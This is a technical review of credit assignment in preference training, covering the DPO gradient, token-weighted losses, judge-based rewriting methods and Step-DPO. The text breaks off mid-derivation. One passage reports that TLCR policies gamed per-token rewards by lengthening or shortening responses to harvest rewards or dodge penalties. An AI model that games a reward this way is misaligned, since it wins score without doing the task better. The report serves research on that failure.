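# Using a stronger model as judge to assign credit within responses in preference optimisation

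## Preference training and the problem of assigning credit within a response

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or program marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the better response and less likely to write text like the worse one. Developers usually apply it once the model can follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe.

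Preference training compares whole responses, although often only part of a response is at fault. For example, a twelve-line algebra solution may go wrong on the ninth line, or a biography may contain one false date among thirty true statements. Deciding how much each part contributed to the success or failure is called credit assignment, an old problem in reinforcement learning. One approach is to have a judge read the response and locate the error. The judge is a second model, usually more capable at the task than the model being trained (the policy). Training can then penalise the faulty words without penalising the rest. How much a judge can add depends on how ordinary preference training treats the parts of a response, which follows from its loss function.

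### The DPO loss and its gradient

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the method that most of this work builds on. DPO trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

Earlier methods used such pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. DPO keeps that objective and drops the reward model. For any reward function, the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and drift is

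$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. $Z(x)$, the partition function, is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is out of reach. Solving the equation for the reward gives

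$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in reward matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that anyone with the two models can compute:

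$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and $m$ is the margin. The logarithms inside the brackets are the log-ratios of the two responses. A log-ratio is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to produce that response.

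A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. Write $\rho_t$ for the contribution of token $t$:

$$\rho_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid c_t)},$$

where $c_t=(x,y_{<t})$ is everything that comes before the token: the prompt $x$ and the response up to that point, $y_{<t}$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient for one pair is

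$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\right].$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ stands outside both sums and does not depend on $t$, so training pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response, and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, with the same coefficient. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and the coefficient is $\beta/2$ for every pair, as in the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026). The coefficient then varies between pairs, shrinking as a pair's margin grows.

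Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the rejected response has 100 tokens, of which 20 are wrong. After some training, the log-ratios are $+2$ for the chosen response and $-1$ for the rejected one. The margin is $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$, $\sigma(-0.3)$ is about 0.426, and the coefficient on each of the 100 tokens is about 0.043. Now suppose a judge picks out the 20 wrong tokens and training masks the other 80 by leaving their terms out of the sum. If the 20 wrong tokens have a combined log-ratio of $-0.4$, the margin becomes $0.1\times(2+0.4)=0.24$ and $\sigma(-0.24)$ is about 0.440.

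| | Ordinary DPO | 80 correct tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio counted for the rejected response | −1 | −0.4 |
| Margin | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Coefficient on each of the 20 wrong tokens | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Coefficient on each of the 80 correct tokens | 0.043 | 0 |

The mask barely changes the pressure on the wrong tokens. Nearly all of its effect is to relieve the correct ones.

However, giving every token the same coefficient does not change their probabilities equally. If the policy gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to that token's own raw score is $1-p$, so the probability of a token predicted with near certainty hardly changes at first. Training also pushes a sound phrase both up and down if it appears about as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, so much of the undeserved penalty should cancel out over a large dataset. This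 is presumably why training on whole responses works as well as it does. The case for finer credit is strongest when data are scarce, responses are long, or the same correct material appears repeatedly in rejected responses.

### Pairs that share a prefix

DPO can be made local without changing the loss by training on two responses that begin with the same $k$ tokens. At each of these positions, the token and everything before it are identical in both responses, so $\rho^+_t=\rho^-_t$ and the two terms cancel exactly in the margin and its gradient. If both responses share a correct opening and diverge only at the error, ordinary DPO applies no direct pressure to the opening. Step-DPO, which trains on the first wrong step of a solution, relies on this cancellation.

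The cancellation stops at the first token where the responses differ. Later tokens may be identical, but the policy predicts them from different preceding text, so their terms no longer match. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analysed two responses that differ at one token in the middle. They used a simplified model with directly adjustable next-token probabilities, and assumed that the shared ending is at least as likely after the right token as after the wrong one. Under these conditions, one DPO step leaves the probability of the prefix unchanged, raises the probability of the right token, and lowers the probabilities of the shared tokens after it in the chosen response. The chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

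They checked this on GPT-2 small, an old language model, by training it to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answer was only the label, "Positive" or "Negative", training raised the probability of the chosen answer. When the same words followed the label in both responses, training lowered that probability, and lowered it more with the longer ending. So with a minimal correction in the middle of a long response, DPO is local before the error but only roughly local after it.

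Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, met the same difficulty when training models to extract structured records from text. Their chosen and rejected records shared nearly all their brackets and field names and differed in only a few labels, so much of the update went to formatting, which they call "gradient dilution". On a task of coding clinical communication with Llama-3.1-8B, DPO improved the F1 score for the main labels by 0.25 points over supervised training, while TAB-PO improved it by 3.89. TAB-PO adds a term that raises the probability of correct tokens where the policy is unsure of them, but it leaves DPO's own term unweighted. The result is therefore better evidence that near-identical pairs cause problems for DPO than that weighting tokens solves the problem.

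### Weighting the tokens

Where the responses do not share a convenient prefix, the direct remedy is to give each token a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{w}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t w^+_t\rho^+_t-\beta\sum_t w^-_t\rho^-_t\right)\right].$$

If $m_w$ is the new margin inside the $\sigma$, the coefficient on a rejected token is $\beta\,w^-_t\,\sigma(-m_w)$. Setting every weight to 1 recovers DPO, and setting the weights of correct tokens to 0 gives the mask in the example. The gradient on a shared prefix now cancels only if its tokens have the same weights in both responses, so a judge that annotates only the rejected response can leave a net gradient on an opening where ordinary DPO would have none.

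Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, derived this form for positive weights by letting the penalty for drift vary from token to token, with strength $\beta w_t$ at token $t$. The weights prevent the cancellation of partition functions that made DPO practical. Each position now has its own partition function, which depends on the text so far. Once the responses diverge, these functions no longer match, which leaves a remainder inside $\sigma$ that cannot be computed. Zhu and colleagues drop it. The remainder does not depend on the policy being trained, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function, so dropping the remainder changes neither the maximum nor the direction of improvement.

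That argument holds for a single pair, but the remainder differs between pairs in a dataset. Because it is part of the factor that determines how much each pair counts, dropping it changes the balance between pairs. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), whose method *Se-DPO* uses the same form of loss, acknowledge in a footnote that this loss approximates their original objective. A weight of exactly zero departs further from the theory, because the derivation in *TGDPO* divides by the weight. A hard mask may work well, but it isn't covered by DPO's proof that the policy with the lowest loss also makes the best trade-off between reward and drift.

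The derivation also ties a large weight to a strong penalty for drift at that token, which is awkward because someone correcting an error wants that token to move. The two are partly compatible, since a large weight pushes harder at each step but reaches a given margin after less movement. Zhao and colleagues define their weights the other way round, as $\beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the penalty at token $t$, so a large weight means more freedom. However, their own formula for the token reward implies $\beta_t/\beta$. It seems safest to treat token weights as a practical device and judge them by results.

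### Token rewards that DPO learns implicitly

An objection to the whole enterprise is that DPO may already assign credit to tokens by itself. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) made the argument in *From r to Q\**. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state $s_t$ is the text so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the reward that the best policy can expect from there on, with the penalty for drift taken into account. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

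$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio, the very quantity that DPO adds up. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change it makes to the prospects of the response. Summed over a response, the values cancel in sequence and leave the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the bare prompt, which is common to both responses and drops out of the comparison. A policy trained only on whole-response labels should therefore end up with strongly negative log-ratios at the tokens where a response goes wrong. (Unequal weights break this chain of cancellations, which is another way to see where the remainder in the weighted loss comes from.)

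Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250K and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's token rewards changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. They give only examples of this kind and report no success rate.

The theory describes the best policy for a given reward, but a finite set of preference pairs may not determine that reward. Preference labels constrain only the total reward of each response. Adding $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text that is zero when the response ends, shifts credit between tokens without changing any preference. With few pairs, many allocations of credit fit the labels equally well.

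Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, show cases where DPO settled on a bad one. A prompt asked for the word "Test" with only its first letter capitalised, the response was entirely in capitals, and DPO's implicit reward for it was positive. It was also positive for a wrong count of the dogs in a question. Their remedy is to supply token rewards from outside the preference labels. A model computes each token's probability under two prompts, one asking for a better version of the response and one for a worse version. The logarithm of the ratio between them, squeezed into the range from −0.5 to 0.5, is the token's reward $\hat r_t$. T-REG leaves the DPO loss as it is and adds, for both responses in the pair, the term

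$$-\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\sum_t\beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength and training treats $\sigma(-m)$ as a constant. Tokens with positive rewards rise and tokens with negative rewards fall, while the DPO term continues to enforce the label on the whole response. Zhou and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expected automatic token labels to be noisy.

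With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, T-REG raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, from DPO's 47.0% to 50.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the win rate rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. A variant that used DPO's own implicit rewards instead of the prompted ones reached 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 36.9% on Arena-Hard, so most of the gain on the difficult requests came from the prompted rewards. The labeller was the reference model, so the experiment doesn't show how much more a stronger labeller would add. Comparing probabilities token by token also works best if the labeller and the policy share a token vocabulary, which limits the choice of stronger models.

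TGDPO instead reuses the implicit rewards. Zhu and colleagues train a DPO model, compute its token rewards $\hat r_t$, and then train again with weights $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in the chosen response and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in the rejected one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 30.4% to 34.3% with one source of preference labels and from 36.2% to 40.5% with another. In the second setting, however, the win rate on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 46.3% to 45.0%. They also drew token rewards from two DPO models with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%, and the resulting policies had similar win rates of 42.8% and 43.9%. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but one would also expect similar results if much of the gain had little to do with locating errors accurately.

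The implicit rewards also change during training. Zhao and colleagues tracked the weights that Se-DPO derives from them and found that the top fifth of tokens by weight early in training overlapped with the top fifth at the end by only 33.6%. Se-DPO therefore recomputes its weights throughout training. In its best setting, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

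TGDPO and Se-DPO draw only on the preference labels and the probabilities of the models in training. If the policy has not learned that a date is false, its implicit rewards can come to reflect the error only through pairs in which the date determined the preference. A judge with the correct date can mark the error in a single response. This is the main reason to expect outside labels to help, and it applies only to the extent that the judge is more accurate than the policy.

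### Outcome rewards and GRPO

Reinforcement learning without preference pairs has the same problem in a simpler form. In mathematics and programming, training often uses an outcome reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $R_i$, the advantage $A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j$, which the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response in proportion to $A_i$. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each token of a correct attempt gets $+0.75$ and each token of a failed one gets $-0.25$, even if it belongs to a sound step. When several rewards are combined into one advantage, training can even reward an error. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*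 (2026) describes a database query that was wrong only in the column it selected, where the shared advantage rewarded the entire query. Training on new samples averages out some of this noise. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, considers uniform credit reasonable for single solutions of some thousands of tokens but far weaker for agents, whose runs can take dozens of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. CAPO adds a judge to this kind of training to mark the wrong steps.

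### What a judge can return

Zhang sorts 69 papers on credit assignment, published up to July 2026, by granularity (the unit that receives credit) and by method. The unit may be a token, a segment, a step or turn, or one agent among several. Some papers estimate credit by sampling many continuations from an intermediate point, some train a value function, some ask a language model to act as critic, and others borrow measures from game theory or information theory. A stronger judge is a critic in this scheme and can work at any granularity. Zhang counts a critic's verdict as a proxy for credit until someone has calibrated it, for example by changing the step and checking whether the outcome changes.

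How a judge's verdict can be used in the loss depends on its form. The judge may rewrite the response, correcting it with as few changes as possible. Comparing the two texts then shows which words were faulty, and the corrected text can also serve as the chosen response, but the judge must be able to do the task as well as criticise it. Giving only the number of the first wrong step requires less of the judge. The response can then be cut at that step and a better continuation collected, so that the prefix shared by the two versions cancels in the loss. However, the step number doesn't indicate how bad the mistake was.

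A severity score for each sentence or segment records how serious its errors are. *2D-DPO* (2024) scales each segment's log-ratio by its score. Someone still has to decide how to convert severity into a penalty, including how much more to penalise a grave error than a slight one. A judge could avoid this conversion by giving weights directly, since these can be used as $w_t$ in the weighted loss. But a language model asked for a hundred weights has little basis for choosing 0.7 over 0.6. TwDPO instead computes its weights from a model's probabilities, attention and gradients.

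## Minimal rewriting by a stronger model to mark faulty words

Several training methods built in 2023 and 2024, mostly for reinforcement learning, treat the words changed in a minimal rewrite as the faulty ones. Much of the later work has looked for ways to weight tokens without a rewriter.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, introduced the first of these methods, FIGA. They sampled responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and kept 17,333 poor ones for which they had a much better reference answer. ChatGPT then revised each response with the reference answer in view. If $\hat y$ is the original response and $\tilde y$ the revision, the loss is

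$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in\text{added}}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})+0.5\sum_{t\in\text{removed}}\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t}).$$

Training raises the probability of words ChatGPT added, lowers the probability of words it removed, and ignores the rest. The average of a reward-model score and six benchmarks rose from 31.7 to 34.9, compared with 32.7 for DPO. Unlike DPO's loss, this one has no reference model and no factor that shrinks as training succeeds, so nothing in it stops the probability of a removed word from continuing to fall.

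### From a rewrite to token labels

*TLCR* (token-level continuous reward; Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as the rewriter. It used a public set of 112,000 human preference pairs about helpful and harmless conversation. The rewriting prompt contains the user's request and both responses, with instructions to compare them, work out why people preferred the chosen one, and modify the rejected one with minimal editing. Because the prompt includes the chosen response, GPT-4 doesn't have to infer what people like in general.

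The chosen response is a poor substitute for the rewrite, because two independent answers usually differ in wording throughout. In Guo and colleagues' data, turning a response into its reference answer took 76 edits on average, but turning it into ChatGPT's revision took only 39.

Both groups find the changed words with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Let $E(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the original, $u$, and the first $j$ words of the rewrite, $v$. Then

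$$E(i,j)=\min\{E(i-1,j)+1,\;\;E(i,j-1)+1,\;\;E(i-1,j-1)+[u_i\neq v_j]\},$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they match. The three options are to delete $u_i$, to add $v_j$, and to pair the two words, at no cost if they are the same. A program starts from $E(i,0)=i$ and $E(0,j)=j$, fills in the other values, and traces back the choices that gave the smallest total.

Suppose the policy wrote the ten-word sentence "The Moon slowly orbits the Earth once every 40 days", and the rewriter returned "The Moon orbits the Earth about once every 27 days".

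| Original | The | Moon | slowly | orbits | the | Earth | | once | every | 40 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewrite** | The | Moon | | orbits | the | Earth | about | once | every | 27 | days |
| **Edit** | | | delete | | | | add | | | substitute | |

The distance is 3. A comparison position by position would have flagged five words, because deleting "slowly" shifts the words after it. In TLCR, "slowly" and "40" get the label negative, "about" and "27" get the label positive, and all other words are neutral. (In practice the units are tokens.)

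### Continuous rewards in TLCR

GPT-4 takes no part in the reinforcement learning itself. Its labels train a discriminator, a version of Llama-2-7B that reads a response up to token $t$ and estimates the probability $D_t$ that the token is positive. The discriminator's loss is

$$-p_t\log D_t-(1-p_t)\log(1-D_t),$$

with a target $p_t$ of 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During reinforcement learning, each token the policy writes earns the reward $r_t=2D_t-1$, which lies between −1 and 1.

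Suppose that, among tokens the discriminator cannot tell apart, a share $q^+$ are positive, a share $q^-$ are negative and the rest are neutral. The loss is then lowest at $D=q^++\tfrac12(1-q^+-q^-)$, which makes the reward $q^+-q^-$. With 10% positive and 30% negative, the reward is −0.2. A small penalty therefore means that GPT-4 edits such tokens inconsistently or rarely, and is a poor measure of how serious the error is.

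The discriminator also has less information than GPT-4 had. Its input includes neither a chosen response nor the rest of the text, so it can penalise a false date only if a 7-billion-parameter model can recognise that the date is false. It did catch some factual errors. For example, when one answer named Elon Musk as the person who runs the company Mars, the discriminator marked the name as negative. On held-out data, it matched 81.4% of the labels derived from GPT-4's rewrites. No person labelled the tokens, but Yoon and colleagues interpret this result as agreement with human preferences.

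The policy was also Llama-2-7B, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO on preference data normally gives a response one score, at its last token, while TLCR gives every token its own reward. The table shows results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | MT-Bench score |
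|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 3.90 |
| PPO, one reward per response, learned from GPT-4's rewrites | 4.21 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
| PPO, one reward per response, learned from the human pairs | 4.68 |
| ReMax, a simpler relative of PPO, one reward per response | 4.76 |
| TLCR with rewards fixed at −1, 0 or 1 | 4.89 |
| TLCR | 5.04 |

In the second row, which uses a single reward per response, GPT-4's rewrites were worse training data than the original human pairs, so access to GPT-4's writing alone can't explain TLCR's advantage. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded the answers, which may have favoured TLCR. However, five human annotators choosing among four methods' responses also picked TLCR's 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

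Rewarding every token gives the policy a new way to hack the judge, which means getting higher rewards from it without doing the task better. When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses, which collected more positive rewards. When they removed the positive rewards, it wrote shorter responses, which avoided penalties.

### Rewriting when the correct answer is known

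*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies rewriting to mathematics and question answering, where the rewriter has a correct reference solution to work from. In its method, RLMEC, Claude 2 identifies the first wrong step in a failed solution and then corrects the solution with minimal changes. A smaller model learns both tasks from Claude 2's examples and becomes the reward model.

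This generative reward model produces rewrites, and RLMEC computes rewards from its probabilities. The model has learned to copy sound tokens and replace wrong ones, so the probability $P_t$ that it gives to the policy's own token indicates whether the token should stay. The reward is $P_t-0.5$, clipped to between −0.1 and 0 in a wrong solution and between 0 and 0.5 in a correct one. In a wrong solution, a token with $P_t=0.9$ therefore gets a reward of 0, and one with $P_t=0.2$ gets −0.1. RLMEC adds an imitation term that trains the policy to write the corrected solution, with extra weight on the changed tokens.

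For question answering, the policies were Llama 2 models trained on about 15,700 questions. For mathematics, they were versions of MAmmoTH, a model already trained on mathematics, which were trained further on 118,000 problems. At 13 billion parameters, RLMEC raised average accuracy from 64.7% to 68.6% on four question-answering tests and from 41.0% to 44.3% on four mathematics tests. DPO raised the question-answering average to 66.4% but lowered the mathematics average to 30.1%. The strongest baseline in mathematics, at 43.1%, was ordinary fine-tuning on data that included Claude 2's rewrites.

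That baseline suggests that much of the benefit came from the corrected text, and removing parts of RLMEC points the same way:

| Version of RLMEC (13B) | ECQA (common-sense questions) | ARC (science questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 45.1% |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.8% | 64.5% | 58.4% | 44.5% |
| Without the imitation term | 74.3% | 61.3% | 7.4% | 20.1% |

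Token-level supervision added less than a point of accuracy on every test, but the policy could barely do school mathematics without corrected solutions to imitate. Replacing the 7B policy's 7B reward model with a 13B one lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.3% on question answering and from 38.2% to 37.5% in mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reward model built from the same base model as the policy gives more suitable feedback because the two produce similar text.

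### Rewritten responses as preference pairs

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies rewriting to general instructions. Claude 2 edited the rejected responses in AlpacaFarm, a simulated environment for preference training, without seeing the chosen ones. Each original and its edited version then formed a preference pair for training a reward model that scores each token. A response's total score is the average of its token rewards, and the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the edited version's score above the original's. If the two versions are equally long and their shared tokens receive equal rewards, those rewards cancel and only the edited tokens affect the loss. As with DPO, the rewards cancel only approximately after the first edit.

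The policy was LLaMA-7B, and Claude compared its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Claude preferred the policy's answers in 51.6% of cases when it was trained with token rewards, and in 51.2% when it was trained on the same edited pairs with one reward per response. PPO on ordinary preference pairs reached 46.5%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so token rewards made no detectable difference to quality compared with one reward per response. With token rewards, however, PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four.

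This appears to conflict with TLCR, where rewrites without token rewards did worse than the human pairs. The TLCR comparison is better controlled, since Yoon and colleagues trained both versions themselves. Xu and colleagues took the 46.5% from the AlpacaFarm paper, and in their study a Claude model both edited the training data and judged the results. The two groups also used different data and rewriters, so it is unclear how much token rewards add to edited pairs.

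### Marking passages without rewriting them

A judge can also quote the good and bad passages of a response instead of rewriting it. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, where they call the method RELC and the judge a critic. They prompt the critic with a definition of what to look for and worked examples, and instruct it to mark the shortest passage it can. When the task is to control sentiment, tokens in a positive passage get +1 and those in a negative passage get −1. RELC adds these rewards to the usual score for the whole response, but gives them a smaller weight.

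Cao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a critic of GPT-2 Large, a much weaker model, and Llama 2 7B as a critic of its own output. GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B were both trained on a set of 85,000 prompts to continue web text without toxic language. For the test, each trained model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1.

| | GPT-3.5 over GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 over itself |
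|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of the worst continuation, PPO | 0.218 | 0.276 |
| The same, RELC | 0.133 | 0.176 |
| Chance of at least one toxic continuation, PPO | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| The same, RELC | 0.7% | 3.7% |

The stronger critic reduced the average worst score by 39%, and self-critique reduced it by 36%. Toxic language is probably easy to recognise even for a model that produces it, so a stronger critic would add little. The policies also differed between the two setups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's strength. A fair test would use both critics with the same policy, on a task where the weaker critic often misses errors.

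GPT-3.5 helped GPT-2 Large on the other tasks too. After training on 25,000 film reviews, the policy gave positive continuations to 59.1% of negative openings, against 43.1% with PPO. A model of human preferences scored its summaries of Reddit posts at 3.88, against 3.25 for PPO. Human raters also preferred its summaries.

When Cao and colleagues instead gave the extra rewards to randomly chosen tokens, in about the same proportion as the critic had marked, the benefit disappeared. This is the most direct evidence among these methods that the location of the marks matters. In another experiment, where the main reward was a summary's word overlap with a human-written one, the critic's marks did not significantly speed up learning. The critic was not given the human summary, so it had little basis for predicting which words would match.

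### Whether an edited word is a wrong word

In the sentence about the Moon, only the change from 40 to 27 corrects a mistake. Removing "slowly" is a matter of style, but "40" and "slowly" get the same negative label. Xu and colleagues encourage such edits because their prompt requests minimal changes that make the response "more helpful" and does not mention errors. In one of their examples, an explanation of a type of image-generating system needed no correction, but Claude 2 changed "fake" to "artificially generated" and added a closing sentence.

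When Guo and colleagues penalised every word that the rewriter removed, the average score fell from the untrained model's 31.7 to 28.1. FIGA reached 34.9 by penalising a removed word only if the policy gave it a probability above about 0.55. Penalising only the removed words below that threshold gave 29.3, and penalising none gave 34.2. Most of FIGA's gain therefore came from the words the rewriter added.

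The fall to 28.1 shows that indiscriminate penalties are harmful, but not how many of the labels were mistaken. The damage came from words to which the policy already gave low probability. Penalising these is risky even when they are wrong, because their gradients are large and nothing in FIGA's loss limits how far their probability falls.

Omissions are harder to mark because the missing words are not in the response. In a small check of 20 Alpaca responses, Guo and colleagues' annotators found that 35% lacked detail and 20% were inaccurate. Suppose a response reads "Take two tablets daily." and the rewriter changes it to "Take two tablets daily with food." The policy's mistake was to write the full stop after "daily", but the rewrite also contains a full stop, so the alignment labels it neutral. The positive labels on "with food" can still teach the policy what to add, but a method that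 only penalises faulty words gets no training signal from this pair.

Changes can also spread forward from an earlier mistake. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with a response that names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The correction replaces iron with aluminium, and then has to replace a later sentence about iron's role in minerals and the Earth's magnetic field. That sentence was true and changed only because the list did, but its removed words still count as faulty. Similarly, in mathematics, one wrong sum can alter every number after it.

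RLMEC partly handles this. Claude 2 first finds the earliest wrong step, and the reward model then scores each token given the policy's own text up to that point. A number that follows correctly from an earlier error may therefore still get a high probability, though the reference solution in the prompt pushes that probability down. *GAW-PO* (2026), which computes token weights from gradients without a rewriter, includes examples of the desired pattern, in which tokens that start an error get more weight than those that continue it. In a response that opened a code block against instructions, the opening marker got a larger weight than the closing one. In a response that invented a drug combination, the tokens that introduced it got high weights and those that completed its name got low ones.

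### Work after 2024

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, objects that rewriting depends on costly, often proprietary models and that the quality of its labels is limited by how precisely the rewriter can edit. The second objection is stronger, since Guo and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's revisions for their whole dataset cost only $21.45. Newer models should edit more precisely than ChatGPT or Claude 2 did, but precision alone won't solve the problems with omissions and knock-on changes, which arise when the two texts are compared.

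Nikulkov's alternative needs only preference labels for whole responses. It trains a reward model to predict the finished response's score at every token, so a sudden drop marks a likely error. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the 10. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematics, an 8B model trained this way averaged 44.9 out of 100, while a 72B model trained on labelled steps reached 78.3. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the difference in size. *PORT* (2026) also avoids outside reward models, and weights tokens to make preference training less sensitive to wrong labels.

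Some DPO methods still use minimal edits. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares the rejected response with a "pseudo-winning" version of it and adjusts the weights of the tokens that differ. Much as FIGA's filter does, the method penalises differing tokens in the rejected response more heavily where the policy was confident, and rewards those in the pseudo-winning version more where the policy was unsure. Other researchers have had a stronger model revise image descriptions sentence by sentence, or used GPT-4's corrections of mathematical steps as training targets.

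## Step-DPO: training on the first wrong step

Identifying the first wrong step is less work for a judge than rewriting the whole response. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) used this kind of judgement in *Step-DPO*, a version of DPO for mathematical problems. They observed that most wrong solutions start well and go wrong somewhere in the middle, so Step-DPO compares one wrong step with one better step.

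### From a wrong solution to a preference pair

The pipeline has three stages. First, the policy's starting model solves problems with known answers. Each response opens with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", which makes the model number its steps, and Lai and colleagues keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer. GPT-4 or a person then checks each solution in order and records the number $k$ of the first wrong step. In the last stage, the starting model receives the problem and the $k-1$ correct steps, and writes several new continuations. Lai and colleagues keep those that reach the right answer, and take only the next step from one of them. (Reinforcement learning methods that retry from a located error resample in much the same way.)

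In one example from the Step-DPO paper, the problem is to find the least positive integer $x$ for which $x+4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The starting model correctly reduced this to finding a positive number equivalent to $2104-4609=-2505$. In step 4 it added a multiple of 12 but wrote $-2505+12\times 210=30$ instead of 15, and in steps 5 and 6 it derived $x=6$ from the 30. In a new continuation from step 3, the model divided $-2505$ by 12, found a remainder of $-9$, and added 12 to get the correct answer, 3.

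| Part of the example | Content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | Reduce the problem to −2505 | Context for both versions of step 4 |
| Step 4, original | −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 | Rejected step |
| Step 4, resampled | Remainder −9, then −9 + 12 = 3 | Chosen step |
| Steps 5–6, original | Derive 6 from 30 | None |
| Later steps, resampled | Give the answer 3 | None, after the check on the answer |

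Write $s_{<k}$ for the correct steps, $s_k^-$ for the rejected step and $s_k^+$ for the chosen one. The loss is

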